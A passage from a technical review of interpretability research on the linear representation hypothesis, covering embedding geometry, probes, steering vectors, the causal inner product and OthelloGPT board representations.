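These directions are readable and partly causal, but they encode token identity rather than semantic content. They add substance to the vocabulary-direction account's claim about identity, which is otherwise true by construction, since even a random vector could identify "hatred" without having anything in common with the vectors for "house" and "hat". For the LRH, they are examples of features that a model represents as directions in its first activations.

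### How training produces the structure

GPT-J could have learned about spelling from text that spells words out or plays on their letters, though MW and JB leave the mechanism open. There is more evidence about how meaning gets into the embeddings. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed this process in Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B, two models whose developers had released snapshots from throughout training. Both models have separate input and output matrices. At each snapshot, Papadimitriou and Prince measured the distances between word vectors and compared them with people's judgements of how similar the words are.

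The match with human judgements nearly reached its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. The match with grammatical categories, such as part of speech, generally peaked at about 15% of training. The input and output matrices behaved much alike in these tests. Much of the other evidence comes from tied models, which use the same vectors for input and output, but in Pythia and OLMo, at least, the vectors used only for input also reflect what words mean.

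The embeddings capture similarity between words about as well as older word vectors do, but they capture relatedness less well. "Car" and "truck" are similar, while "car" and "road" are related without being similar. Distances between Pythia's embeddings correlated at 0.56 with human ratings of similarity but at only 0.21 with ratings of relatedness. For GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. A transformer may not need to store the link between "car" and "road" in its embeddings, because attention can connect the two words when they occur together, though Papadimitriou and Prince don't test this.

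Training organises some tokens' embeddings better than others. Each embedding starts as a random vector and changes mainly when its token occurs in the text. Among the thousand most frequent words, only the top hundred ended up in an arrangement unrelated to their random starting one. The rest kept some trace of it, and rarer words presumably keep more. An axis built from rare words therefore partly reflects random starting values. Embeddings also kept changing after their match with human judgements levelled off. The largest late changes moved rare technical nouns closer to their plurals.

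#### Learning from the next token

Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, explain the early phase by working out how each training step changes an embedding. The simplest case is the direct route, on which the embedding goes straight to the output matrix without help from any layer. Each time "morning" comes after "Monday" in the text, training nudges the embedding of "Monday" towards the unembedding vector of "morning". Averaged over the whole text, the push on token *a* is

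P(a) × Σ_b P(b | a) u_b

where P(a) is how often *a* occurs, P(b | a) is the probability that *b* comes next, and u_b is the unembedding vector of *b*. A second term subtracts what the model already predicts. Two tokens that tend to have the same words after them receive pushes in the same direction, so their embeddings become similar. Common tokens also get larger pushes, which fits the finding that they lose their random starting positions first.

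Other routes use more context, such as which token follows *a* when *b* occurred earlier. If the model's initial weights are small, these routes contribute very little at first because their contributions are products of more small numbers. The contributions become comparable in size as the weights grow. Embeddings should therefore reflect simple next-token statistics early in training and richer ones later.

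Yao, Hang and Xu tested this by training a model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens. For the 200 most frequent tokens, the match between embedding similarity and next-token statistics rose to an early peak, then declined to a stable level above zero. A projection of the statistics that included one earlier token predicted the later similarities well, even for tokens held out when fitting it.

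This account avoids the problem that long passages almost never occur twice. The statistics that matter early in training involve only a token and the one that follows it, and these pairs repeat constantly.

The same statistics contain recognisable patterns of meaning. Yao, Hang and Xu counted which tokens follow each day of the week in their training text and plotted the seven distributions in two dimensions. The days formed a cycle in the right order. Numbers formed a curve in roughly numerical order, and colours, countries, family roles and programming languages formed separate groups. These plots describe the training text rather than the trained embeddings, so they show only that the model could have learned a weekday cycle from next-token statistics alone. A cycle of only seven points in a two-dimensional plot is also fairly weak evidence. The evidence for months is stronger, because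 Karkada and colleagues found that they form a circle inside language models as well.

A model may not be able to use the structure in its embeddings. Yao, Hang and Xu trained small networks on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. A network with only attention developed embeddings with a clear mathematical structure but couldn't do the task, while a network with a feed-forward layer developed a similar structure and solved it.

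### Do different models agree?

If the structure comes from the text, models trained on similar text should have similar embeddings. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) tested this within three model families: GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Models in a family share a tokeniser but may have different numbers of dimensions, so their vectors can't be compared directly. The researchers instead computed the cosine between every pair of the same 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these cosines between models.

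Most of the correlations were high. Fine-tuning a Llama 3 model to follow instructions hardly changed its embedding table. But the Gemma 2 models didn't correlate well with one another, and neither did the input matrices of the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output matrices. The output matrices of those Llama models correlated closely. So the evidence for a shared overall geometry comes mostly from vectors that the model uses to predict words, some of which also serve as input vectors.

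The input matrices looked more alike across models when Lee, Weber and colleagues compared small neighbourhoods. They rebuilt each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights adding up to 1. Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling the whole space doesn't change these weights, so they can be compared across models. Most tokens had similar weights in different models, including in Llama 3's input embeddings. Separate input matrices may place the same tokens close together but differ in the relations between distant ones. Most pairs in a random sample of 20,000 tokens are barely related, so comparing all their cosines could miss similarities among close neighbours.

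Neighbourhoods also differ in how many dimensions they fill. The researchers took the 1,200 nearest neighbours of a token and counted the principal components needed to cover 95% of their variation. In GPT-2-medium, "police", with neighbours like "cops" and "NYPD", needed 577 components. The fragment "oit", whose neighbours had nothing obvious in common, needed 635. Random vectors needed about 605. This suggests that only some regions of the embedding space have a readable structure, although the differences are small and the examples were chosen informally.

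Researchers add steering vectors to a model's inner activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more often. Lee, Weber and colleagues used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from a smaller model's unembedding vectors to a larger model's. When they applied this map to the smaller model's steering vectors, the mapped vectors also steered the larger model. This worked, for instance, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the one with 8 billion.

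The researchers fitted the map only to vocabulary vectors, yet it also worked for directions at inner layers. Vocabulary vectors and inner activations must therefore be related in similar ways in the two models. This gives some support to a connection between the two accounts, but it does not establish the constancy claim, because a steering vector can have the same relation to the vocabulary in both models without being close to any axis between words in either.

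### Asking GPT-J to define empty space

The experiments so far checked the embeddings against something outside the model, such as human ratings or a word's actual spelling. In *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) tried to read meaning from the embedding space without such a check, following up on the strange definitions that appeared when the spelling experiments pushed embeddings too far.

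mwatkins chose random points in GPT-J's embedding space, put each into a prompt in place of a token embedding, and had the model complete a sentence beginning "A typical definition of". The definitions depended on the point's distance from the centroid, which is the average of all the token embeddings. At the centroid, GPT-J's definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". At a distance of about 1, where nearly all the real tokens are, most definitions were still about belonging to groups, with some about power and states of being. The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, where many described small round objects, holes, animals or pieces of cloth. Beyond about 500, definitions about groups were again the most common. mwatkins suggested that this looked like a crude and rather bizarre ontology, and asked readers for explanations.

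The post had described the token embeddings as lying where two hollow spheres intersect, one centered on the origin and one on the centroid. Readers pointed out that in thousands of dimensions, the points of an ordinary random cloud lie at nearly the same distance from any chosen point, so the two spheres were not distinctive of token embeddings. mwatkins added a note to the post accepting this.

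The centroid of GPT-J's token vectors is unusually far from the origin, at a distance of about 1.72. A typical token is about 2 from the origin and 1 from the centroid. Two randomly chosen tokens therefore have a cosine of about 0.75 whatever they mean, because their vectors share a large common component. Subtracting one token vector from another, as Kozlowski and colleagues do for each pair of opposites, cancels this component.

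#### Normalisation and the empty prompt

Another reply was that the post had left out normalisation. GPT-J's layers rescale a vector before processing it, so at first its direction is what matters. A random step of length 0.5 from the centroid turns the vector by about 16 degrees, a step of 1 by about 30 degrees and a step of 10 by about 80 degrees. Further out, the direction hardly changes. The "layers" around the centroid therefore differ mostly in angle up to a distance of about 10, and mostly in length after that.

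An embedding's length can still matter later on, because the layers add their results to the residual stream. One reader suggested that this could explain why definitions become vague for enormous vectors. An early attention head might mark the position of the word that the prompt asks about, and a later head might use that mark to retrieve the word's meaning. Next to a huge embedding, the mark would be so small that it would practically disappear in normalisation. The later head then couldn't retrieve the meaning, and the model would give a generic definition. The reader hadn't tested this explanation.

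mwatkins at first found explanations based on normalisation plausible, but then tried the prompt with nothing at all between the quotation marks. GPT-J replied: "A person who is a member of a group." Someone with access to the base version of GPT-4 reported the same answer. mwatkins took this as evidence against normalisation, since the prompt contained no altered embedding.

It seems to fit the explanation quite well, though. If GPT-J gives this definition when there is no word, it would presumably also do so when it can't retrieve anything about the word it has. The definition would then be the model's default for this kind of sentence rather than something encoded at a point in embedding space. The answer also depends on the prompt's wording. When mwatkins asked for the dictionary's definition of a point near the centroid, the usual answer changed from group membership to "to be" or "to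 become".

This leaves the varied definitions at middle distances unexplained. One reader guessed that these vectors resemble the activations for things whose names take several tokens, like "spotted salamander". Or there may be little to explain, because GPT-J has to complete the sentence with something, and a detailed answer to a random vector doesn't show that training gave that vector a meaning.

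#### Directions from tarot cards

In later experiments, mwatkins looked at points on the line between two token embeddings and then at "archetype-based" directions built from tarot cards. For each card, mwatkins used ChatGPT to help list relevant tokens, then calculated the direction that best aligned with their embeddings as a group. mwatkins moved the embeddings of ten ordinary words in small steps along each of the sixteen resulting directions and recorded how GPT-J's definitions changed. Some definitions drifted through what mwatkins described as dream-like continuums of meaning.

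A direction built from related tokens might well have a readable meaning, since the kind–cruel axis is built in much the same way. But a drifting definition is weak evidence for this, because the earlier experiments found that definitions also drift and decay when an embedding moves in a random direction. GPT-J's token embeddings also share a large common component, so the average of even twenty random tokens has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the centroid. Unless one removes that component first, directions from quite different cards could be nearly the same. A fair test would compare each card's direction with directions from random lists of tokens, and ask people who didn't know which was which to match the changed definitions to the cards.

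## What exactly does the linear representation hypothesis say?

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims. Lee and colleagues trace the phrase to a 1976 psychology paper about how people picture numbers along a line. Their search found 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Some of these papers are about pairs of words, some about classifiers and some about changing a model's behaviour, so evidence for one version of the hypothesis may not support another.

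### From a slogan to separate claims

The current usage comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which describes an activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Elhage and colleagues expect networks to work this way because most of a network's computation is linear, and a later layer can read a feature from such a sum with a single inner product. They accept that non-linear representations are possible but suspect that these are usually inefficient.

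Whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. In OthelloGPT, according to Lee and colleagues, linear probes were almost perfectly accurate for "mine" and "yours" but only 62–75% accurate for black and white. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and worked with one that defines it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition is hard to apply because nobody knows how large is large enough.

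Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak and a strong form of the hypothesis. The weak form says that some or many of the features a network uses have their own directions. The strong form says that all or nearly all of them do. Smith thought there was already good evidence for the weak form, but he argued that finding more examples of linear features would do little to establish the strong form.

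Almost nothing could refute the weak form because, as Lee and colleagues put it, a defender can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some" features. The strong form can be refuted, for instance by the circular representations of days and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024).

Smith also separates the LRH from the assumption that each direction has a meaning people can understand. A model might keep a counter for some internal procedure, like the variable that counts the rounds of a loop in a program. It could have its own direction without corresponding to anything in the input or output. That would fit even the strong LRH, but it's hard to see which word's vector would point in that direction.

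The LRH also doesn't explain how a model detects a feature. A direction for Arabic text could come from a simple check for Arabic letters or from something sensitive to grammar. Some knowledge may not have a direction at all. Smith gives the example, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, of a chess program that moves its knights correctly because of how its parts interact, although nothing inside it represents the rule. In a later comment, Smith wrote that he should have said more confidently that the strong hypothesis is wrong. He mainly meant the version in which every direction has a clear meaning. He considers the version without that assumption more defensible, but he doubts it too.

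#### Linear need not mean one-dimensional

*What Is a Linear Representation? What Is a Multidimensional Feature?* (Olah, 2024) defines linearity by two properties: features combine by addition, and scaling a feature's vector corresponds to changing its intensity. Neither property requires a feature to lie on a single line.

Suppose that each day of the week has its own angle in a plane. Scaling holds if a vector at Monday's angle but half as long means that Monday is half as strongly present, as it might be when the text only hints at it. Addition holds if the model can add this vector to the vector for another feature, such as French, and still separate the two. It can do so if the plane is at right angles, or nearly so, to the direction for French. But if the vector's length encoded which week the Monday was in, scaling would fail, because halving the vector would change the date rather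 than how strongly Monday is present.

So a circle of weekdays refutes the claim that every feature has a single direction, but it may be compatible with Olah's definition. When someone reports a circular feature as a counterexample to the LRH, we need to know which claim they mean.

### Word pairs, probes and steering

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, took a different approach and asked what researchers do with a direction once they have one. They found three uses, each with its own version of the hypothesis:

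- **Subspace:** the differences between word pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" all lie along one direction.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the value of the concept from an activation.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to an activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

A concept here is something that can vary by itself and affects the next word, such as male–female or English–French. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Male–female and English–French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

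At the output of a model, the subspace version leads directly to the measurement version. Write h for the final activation and u for an unembedding vector. The softmax makes each token's probability proportional to exp(h · u), so when we compare two tokens the shared denominator cancels:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

If the subspace version holds, u_queen − u_king and u_woman − u_man are both positive multiples of the same direction c. The log-odds of the feminine word over the masculine one are then a positive multiple of h · c for every pair. So c works as a linear probe for whether the next word will be masculine or feminine, even though it wasn't trained as one.

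A trained probe might find a different direction. If most of the French text in its training data were about men, it could learn to associate French with "male". The direction c comes from pairs that differ only in gender, so it doesn't reflect this correlation.

For the intervention version, suppose we add a vector s to h. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" change by s · (u_queen − u_king), which is a positive multiple of s · c. The log-odds of "roi" over "king" change by a multiple of s · c′, where c′ is the direction for English–French. To change gender and nothing else, s therefore needs

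s · c > 0, and s · c′ = 0 for every separable concept.

We can use c itself as s only if c is at right angles to every c′. This depends on the geometry, which the model's predictions don't determine.

### Why predictions do not fix the angles

Take any invertible matrix A. Replace every unembedding vector u by Au and every final activation h by A⁻ᵀh, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The inner products stay the same:

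(A⁻ᵀh) · (Au) = h · (A⁻¹Au) = h · u

We could also add one fixed vector to all the unembedding vectors. This would shift every token's score by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't favour any of these versions over another.

The angles between concepts can still be quite different. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and we stretch the first axis of the unembedding space by two. To compensate, we halve the first coordinate of every activation:

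| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First concept | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Second concept | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Cosine between the concepts | 0 | 0.6 |
| Final activation | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Log-odds for the first concept | 4 | 4 |
| Log-odds for the second concept | 2 | 2 |

Every prediction stays the same, but the concept vectors are no longer at right angles. Their inner product is 4 − 1 = 3 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 3/5.

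This change is easy to make in a real model with separate input and output matrices. The final normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, so we can halve one gain and double the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector. The edited model would behave identically, but the cosines between its unembedding vectors would be different.

One reply is that a trained model has one particular set of weights, and the angles in it are real. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that angles that differ between equivalent versions of a model are facts only about that set of weights and the training run that produced it. Any broader conclusion would need evidence that the angles recur when training starts from a different random seed.

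### The causal inner product

Since the predictions allow many geometries, Park and colleagues choose one by adding a requirement: separable concepts should be at right angles. A causal inner product is any inner product with this property. We can write it as

⟨a, b⟩ = a · Mb

where M is a symmetric matrix that makes ⟨a, a⟩ positive for every nonzero a. The ordinary inner product has M equal to the identity matrix.

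The main benefit of the causal inner product is a formula for steering vectors, s = Mc. With this choice, s · c = ⟨c, c⟩, which is positive, and s · c′ = ⟨c, c′⟩, which is zero for every concept c′ separable from c. These are the two conditions for changing one concept by itself, and no other direction satisfies them if there are enough separable concepts to span the space. The causal inner product unifies the three versions of the hypothesis in the sense that word pairs give a direction c that works as a probe, and M turns c into a direction that works for steering.

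In the stretched example, the matrix that divides the first coordinate by four makes (2, 1) and (2, −1) orthogonal again. It turns the first concept's probe direction (2, 1) into the steering vector (0.5, 1). Adding this vector to an activation raises the first concept's log-odds by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged. Adding the probe direction instead would raise the first concept's log-odds by 5 and the second's by 3, so someone who steered with it might conclude that the model entangles the two concepts.

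To find M without listing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues make an assumption about vocabulary. If we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it's French should tell us almost nothing about whether it's masculine or feminine. (This may not be true of words drawn from ordinary text, in which French words might occur more often in passages about men.) The readings s · u and s′ · u for two separable concepts should then be uncorrelated across tokens, which means that

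s · Σs′ = 0

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. If M = Σ⁻¹, then s = Σ⁻¹c and s′ = Σ⁻¹c′, and the equation becomes c · Σ⁻¹c′ = 0, as the causal inner product requires. Other matrices would also fit, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among them, so they use this simple one. It amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors and then measuring ordinary angles.

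#### Tests on Llama-2

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 with 27 concepts. They took 22 from the BATS analogy benchmark, four from pairs of languages, and one from common words and their rarer synonyms. For each word pair, they built the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs were much better aligned with the concept's direction than random word pairs were. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

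This is good evidence for the subspace version at the output. It also supports the axis claim about unembedding vectors, since Park and colleagues built the directions entirely from the vocabulary.

The tests of measurement and intervention are less informative. In the measurement test, a direction built from French and Spanish word pairs separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias. But the inner product of that direction with the final activation is in effect the log-odds of a Spanish next word over a French one, so the test mostly confirms that Llama-2 continues French text in French.

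In the intervention tests, the researchers added increasing amounts of the male–female steering vector to the final activation for "Long live the". "Queen" overtook "king" at the smallest amount, and by the third "king" had dropped out of the five most likely words. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman" rather than "queen". Some of this is arithmetic, because changing the final activation directly changes the scores. That doesn't guarantee that sensible words will rank highest, but in these examples they did.

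Most pairs of concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Some exceptions made sense: capitalisation overlapped with several language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns. Ordinary angles showed some of the same pattern, which surprised Park and colleagues because the training objective gives no reason to expect it. Whitening brought some pairs closer to orthogonal, such as word frequency and unrelated concepts, but in Kozlowski and colleagues' tests it made axes match human ratings less well.

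### Would random concepts look the same?

Near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B.

The dispute about this began with a sequel to Park and colleagues' paper. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the theory from pairs to categories such as "animal". They argue that changing how likely the next word is to name an animal shouldn't change the odds that it names a mammal rather than a bird. From this they derive that the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and they report this pattern in Gemma-2B.

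Golechha and Nandi (2024), in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, ran the code from an early version of that paper on two new lists. One list grouped words by emotion, and the other grouped words into made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots for both looked much like those for animals. Words for joy were centred near zero on the sadness axis, although the researchers expected opposites to have negative values. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same geometry after replacing the trained unembedding vectors with random ones.

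They also showed how whitening can produce the result. Whitening makes the token vectors as orthogonal to each other as it can. If there were at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make them exactly orthogonal. Suppose it has done so for "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", with vectors t, p and j of length 1. The natural vector for this category is the average,

m = (t + p + j) / 3

Then t · m = 1/3 and m · m = 1/3, so m · (t − m) = 0. The category vector m is exactly orthogonal to t − m, as the theory predicts for "animal" and "mammal", even though this category is meaningless. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that the result should still hold approximately.

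#### The reply

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on Golechha and Nandi's post that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. When this author estimated one from the same word lists, the cosine was 0.22 between joy and sadness, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy".

The first number is about ten times what we'd expect from random directions, so joy and sadness are slightly aligned rather than orthogonal, perhaps because both are emotions. We can learn little from the second number, because the cosine between a and a − b is 0.71 for any two unrelated vectors a and b of equal length.

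The same arithmetic weakens one of the controls added to the paper. In this control, a random parent replaced each category's real one and was subtracted from the child, and the cosines between the random parent and the difference were far from zero. Lee and colleagues object that this result is largely trivial. If the child a and the random parent b are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between b and a − b is −0.71, so a random parent would fail the test whatever the model had learned.

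A better control shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which keeps the word lists but breaks the match between each word and its vector. At first, the shuffled categories were orthogonal too, because every mammal in the lists is also an animal and the two averages therefore share words, much as in the toaster example. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from a separately drawn random 70% of its words. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near zero, but those for the shuffled vectors fell to about −0.2.

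The drop is informative because the real cosine can be zero only if the vector for "mammal" contains the whole vector for "animal", even though the two were estimated from partly different words. This can happen if animal words share a component. Shuffled words share none, so their estimates agree only to the extent that the samples overlap.

A simpler test in the same paper supports this conclusion. For each of 593 noun categories, the researchers fitted a vector to 70% of the category's words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where a member should score 1 and a non-member 0, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. With shuffled vectors, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

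It seems best to judge the shared directions separately from the right angles between them. The unembedding vectors of animal words share a direction, which neither high dimensionality nor whitening can explain. But we would expect the directions for two unrelated concepts, like gender and language, to be orthogonal by default, so their orthogonality is poor evidence for the hypothesis.

Even a good steering vector has some effect on other concepts. Adding the plant–animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so individual word pairs shifted quite a lot in both directions.

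### Why training might produce shared directions

If the training objective doesn't reward any particular geometry, it's not obvious why the vector difference between "king" and "queen" should be parallel to the one between "man" and "woman". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons, using a simplified model of language. In this model, each word corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or not and male or female. A context settles some of the next word's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male.

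The first reason concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose that the odds of female over male are some constant r, whatever the other concepts are. A model that has learned this satisfies

h · (u_queen − u_king) = log r = h · (u_woman − u_man)

for every such context. The two differences must then be equal, at least within the space that those activations span, by essentially the same argument that made word2vec's parallelograms exact.

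But the assumption about odds is strong. In real text, men make up a larger share of rulers than of people in general, so the odds of female over male depend on whether the word is royal. Jiang and colleagues therefore give a second reason, based on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its error.

Consider two contexts that do settle gender, one as female with activation h₁ and one as male with activation h₀. Let v be the difference between a feminine word's unembedding vector and that of its masculine partner. A simplified version of the training error for this pair is

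exp(−v · h₁) + exp(v · h₀)

The error shrinks as v · h₁ rises and v · h₀ falls, but it never reaches zero, so v keeps growing. As it grows, gradient descent is known to turn v toward the direction that separates h₁ from h₀ by the widest margin. This direction depends only on h₁ and h₀, which are the same for every word pair. The differences for "king"–"queen" and "man"–"woman" therefore start out random but become parallel as they grow much larger than their starting values.

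The proof holds h₁ and h₀ fixed, but real training changes the activations and unembedding vectors together. Jiang and colleagues present the proof as covering only part of the training problem. In their simulations, which trained both, linear structure appeared even when the concepts depended on one another in randomly chosen ways. They also argue that gradient descent tends to make independent concepts nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, which would explain why Park and colleagues' unwhitened angles made some sense.

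These proofs cover only the last layer because they rely on the softmax acting directly on h · u, and an activation at layer 15 must pass through many more layers first. Park and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their whitening method works only for the final layer. Lee and colleagues warn against citing such theorems to justify probes or steering vectors at inner layers, where researchers mostly use both.

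Lee and colleagues connect the versions algebraically at any layer. If we read a feature as h · v and then add αv to h, the reading rises by α times the squared length of v. This is true of every vector v, including a random one, so the change in our measurement doesn't show that the later layers will respond.

### Whether information is present and whether the model uses it

Two papers from September 2026 respond to this confusion by asking researchers to state their claims more fully. Lee and colleagues argue that "is the LRH true?" isn't well defined unless it specifies a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset, because changing any of these can change the answer. Even "gender" has meant different things in different papers. One studied whether "king" can become "queen", and another studied bias in sentences about nurses.

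Once those choices are fixed, Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims. The first is that the information is present in linear form, meaning that there is a matrix W and a vector b such that the prediction Wh + b has an average error of at most ε on the dataset. The researcher chooses the error measure and ε. The second claim is that the model uses the information. To test it, the researcher changes the representation at that location and checks whether the output changes as it would if the feature were different.

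A successful probe supports only the first claim. In the spelling experiments on GPT-J, for example, probes could detect which letters a token contained, although the model could barely answer questions about those letters. First letters were the only case with evidence that the model also used this information.

Lee and colleagues' definition makes the hypothesis testable, but it is more permissive than it looks. Imagine the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle. Each day's point has a larger inner product with itself than with any other day's point. A matrix W with one row per day could therefore identify the day perfectly, and by this definition the days would be linearly represented. Yet Lee and colleagues list circular days among the counterexamples to the LRH. Both descriptions can be right, because seven labels and a position along one line are different features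 under the definition.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, also distinguish storing features linearly from being able to read them linearly. An activation can be a sum of feature directions even if linear probes can't recover every feature accurately, particularly if there are more features than dimensions. If a linear probe fails, the activation may therefore still be a sum of the kind Elhage and colleagues define.

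### Why a probe is not a steering vector

Yao and colleagues start from equivalent versions of a model, like those in the stretching example. A claim about what the model computes should be true of every version. They then ask how different kinds of vector change from one version to another.

Suppose we replace every activation h by Ah and adjust the rest of the model to compensate. We add steering vectors to activations, so a steering vector v must become Av. We take the inner product of a probe w with an activation, so w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings as before.

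In the stretching example, we halved the first coordinate of every activation. Suppose (1, 1) was both the probe and the steering vector for a concept before the change. The correct steering vector is now (0.5, 1) and the correct probe is (2, 1). The cosine between them has fallen from 1 to 0.8, although the model still makes the same predictions. It is easy to treat the two as the same kind of thing because both are lists of two numbers.

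Yao and colleagues prove that the only general rule for turning probes into steering vectors that works for every invertible change of coordinates is the useless one that turns every probe into zero. Converting one into the other therefore requires an inner product, as in Park and colleagues' formula s = Mc. Researchers who add a probe's weights directly to an activation are choosing the ordinary inner product, often without mentioning it. This may work well, but its success depends partly on that choice.

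A vector's length causes a similar problem. Yao and colleagues discuss a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. In one experiment they added the resulting vector to activations at its full length, and in another they removed from activations their component along that vector's direction. Both experiments affected refusal, and the study reports them as evidence for a single refusal direction. But only the first depends on the vector's length, so they test somewhat different claims.

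The distinction also matters for vocabulary vectors. A token embedding behaves like a steering vector because it is added to the residual stream, while an unembedding vector behaves like a probe because it produces a score through an inner product. Even if a model represented "boat" the same way at both ends, we would have no general reason to expect its input and output vectors for "boat" to point in the same direction. The near-zero cosines that Lopardo and colleagues found between input and output vectors are therefore weaker evidence of a difference in content than they appear. Models with tied matrices use one vector for both roles, which builds in a choice of geometry that untied models don't require.

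## Which features are represented as directions inside the model, and which are not?

Researchers have probed language models for many features but have less often checked whether a model uses what the probe finds. OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on Othello games, is one of the few systems where they have clearly shown both that a probe can find a feature and that the model uses it.

### The Othello board

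OthelloGPT has eight layers, 512 dimensions and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. It learned from sequences of legal moves, with no information about the board or the rules. A move in Othello turns over some of the opponent's discs, so predicting which moves are legal generally requires tracking who owns each square.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the board from OthelloGPT's activations but linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against the LRH. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had the wrong labels. They trained new ones to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the current player, instead of black, white or empty:

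| Method | Accuracy at the first layer tested | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most common state of each square | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A linear probe on an untrained network reached only 37%.

The two sets of labels carry the same information if we know whose turn it is. Black's discs are "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so if a direction gives +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a probe for black would have to flip the sign after every move. A linear probe can't do this because its weights are fixed, but a non-linear probe can combine the value with whose turn it is. So the poor result for black and white is what we'd expect if the model represents "mine" and "yours" linearly.

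Nanda and colleagues also used the directions to intervene on the model. In 1,000 unfinished games, they chose a disc to flip and added the corresponding direction to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction worked even better, with an average of 0.02 errors.

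The "empty" direction is closely linked to the vocabulary, because each move is a token and a square is empty if nobody has played there. The researchers passed each move's token embedding through the matrices of the attention heads in the first layer and compared the result with the "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine was −0.86, so the two point in nearly opposite directions. "Mine" and "yours" can't come from a single token in the same way, since a disc may change color many times after someone plays it.

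In the second half of a game, OthelloGPT often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, perhaps by some shortcut, so the board doesn't explain everything the model does. But adding the directions still changed its moves correctly in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average.

The probe result has held up well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. Still, Othello is an easy case because the moves determine the board exactly and researchers know which features to look for.

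### Place, time and truth

Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from the activations of ordinary language models (Llama 2 and Pythia). Lee and colleagues count these results as evidence for the LRH. The main evidence comes from reading the features rather than changing them, so it shows that the information is present but gives little indication of whether the models use it.

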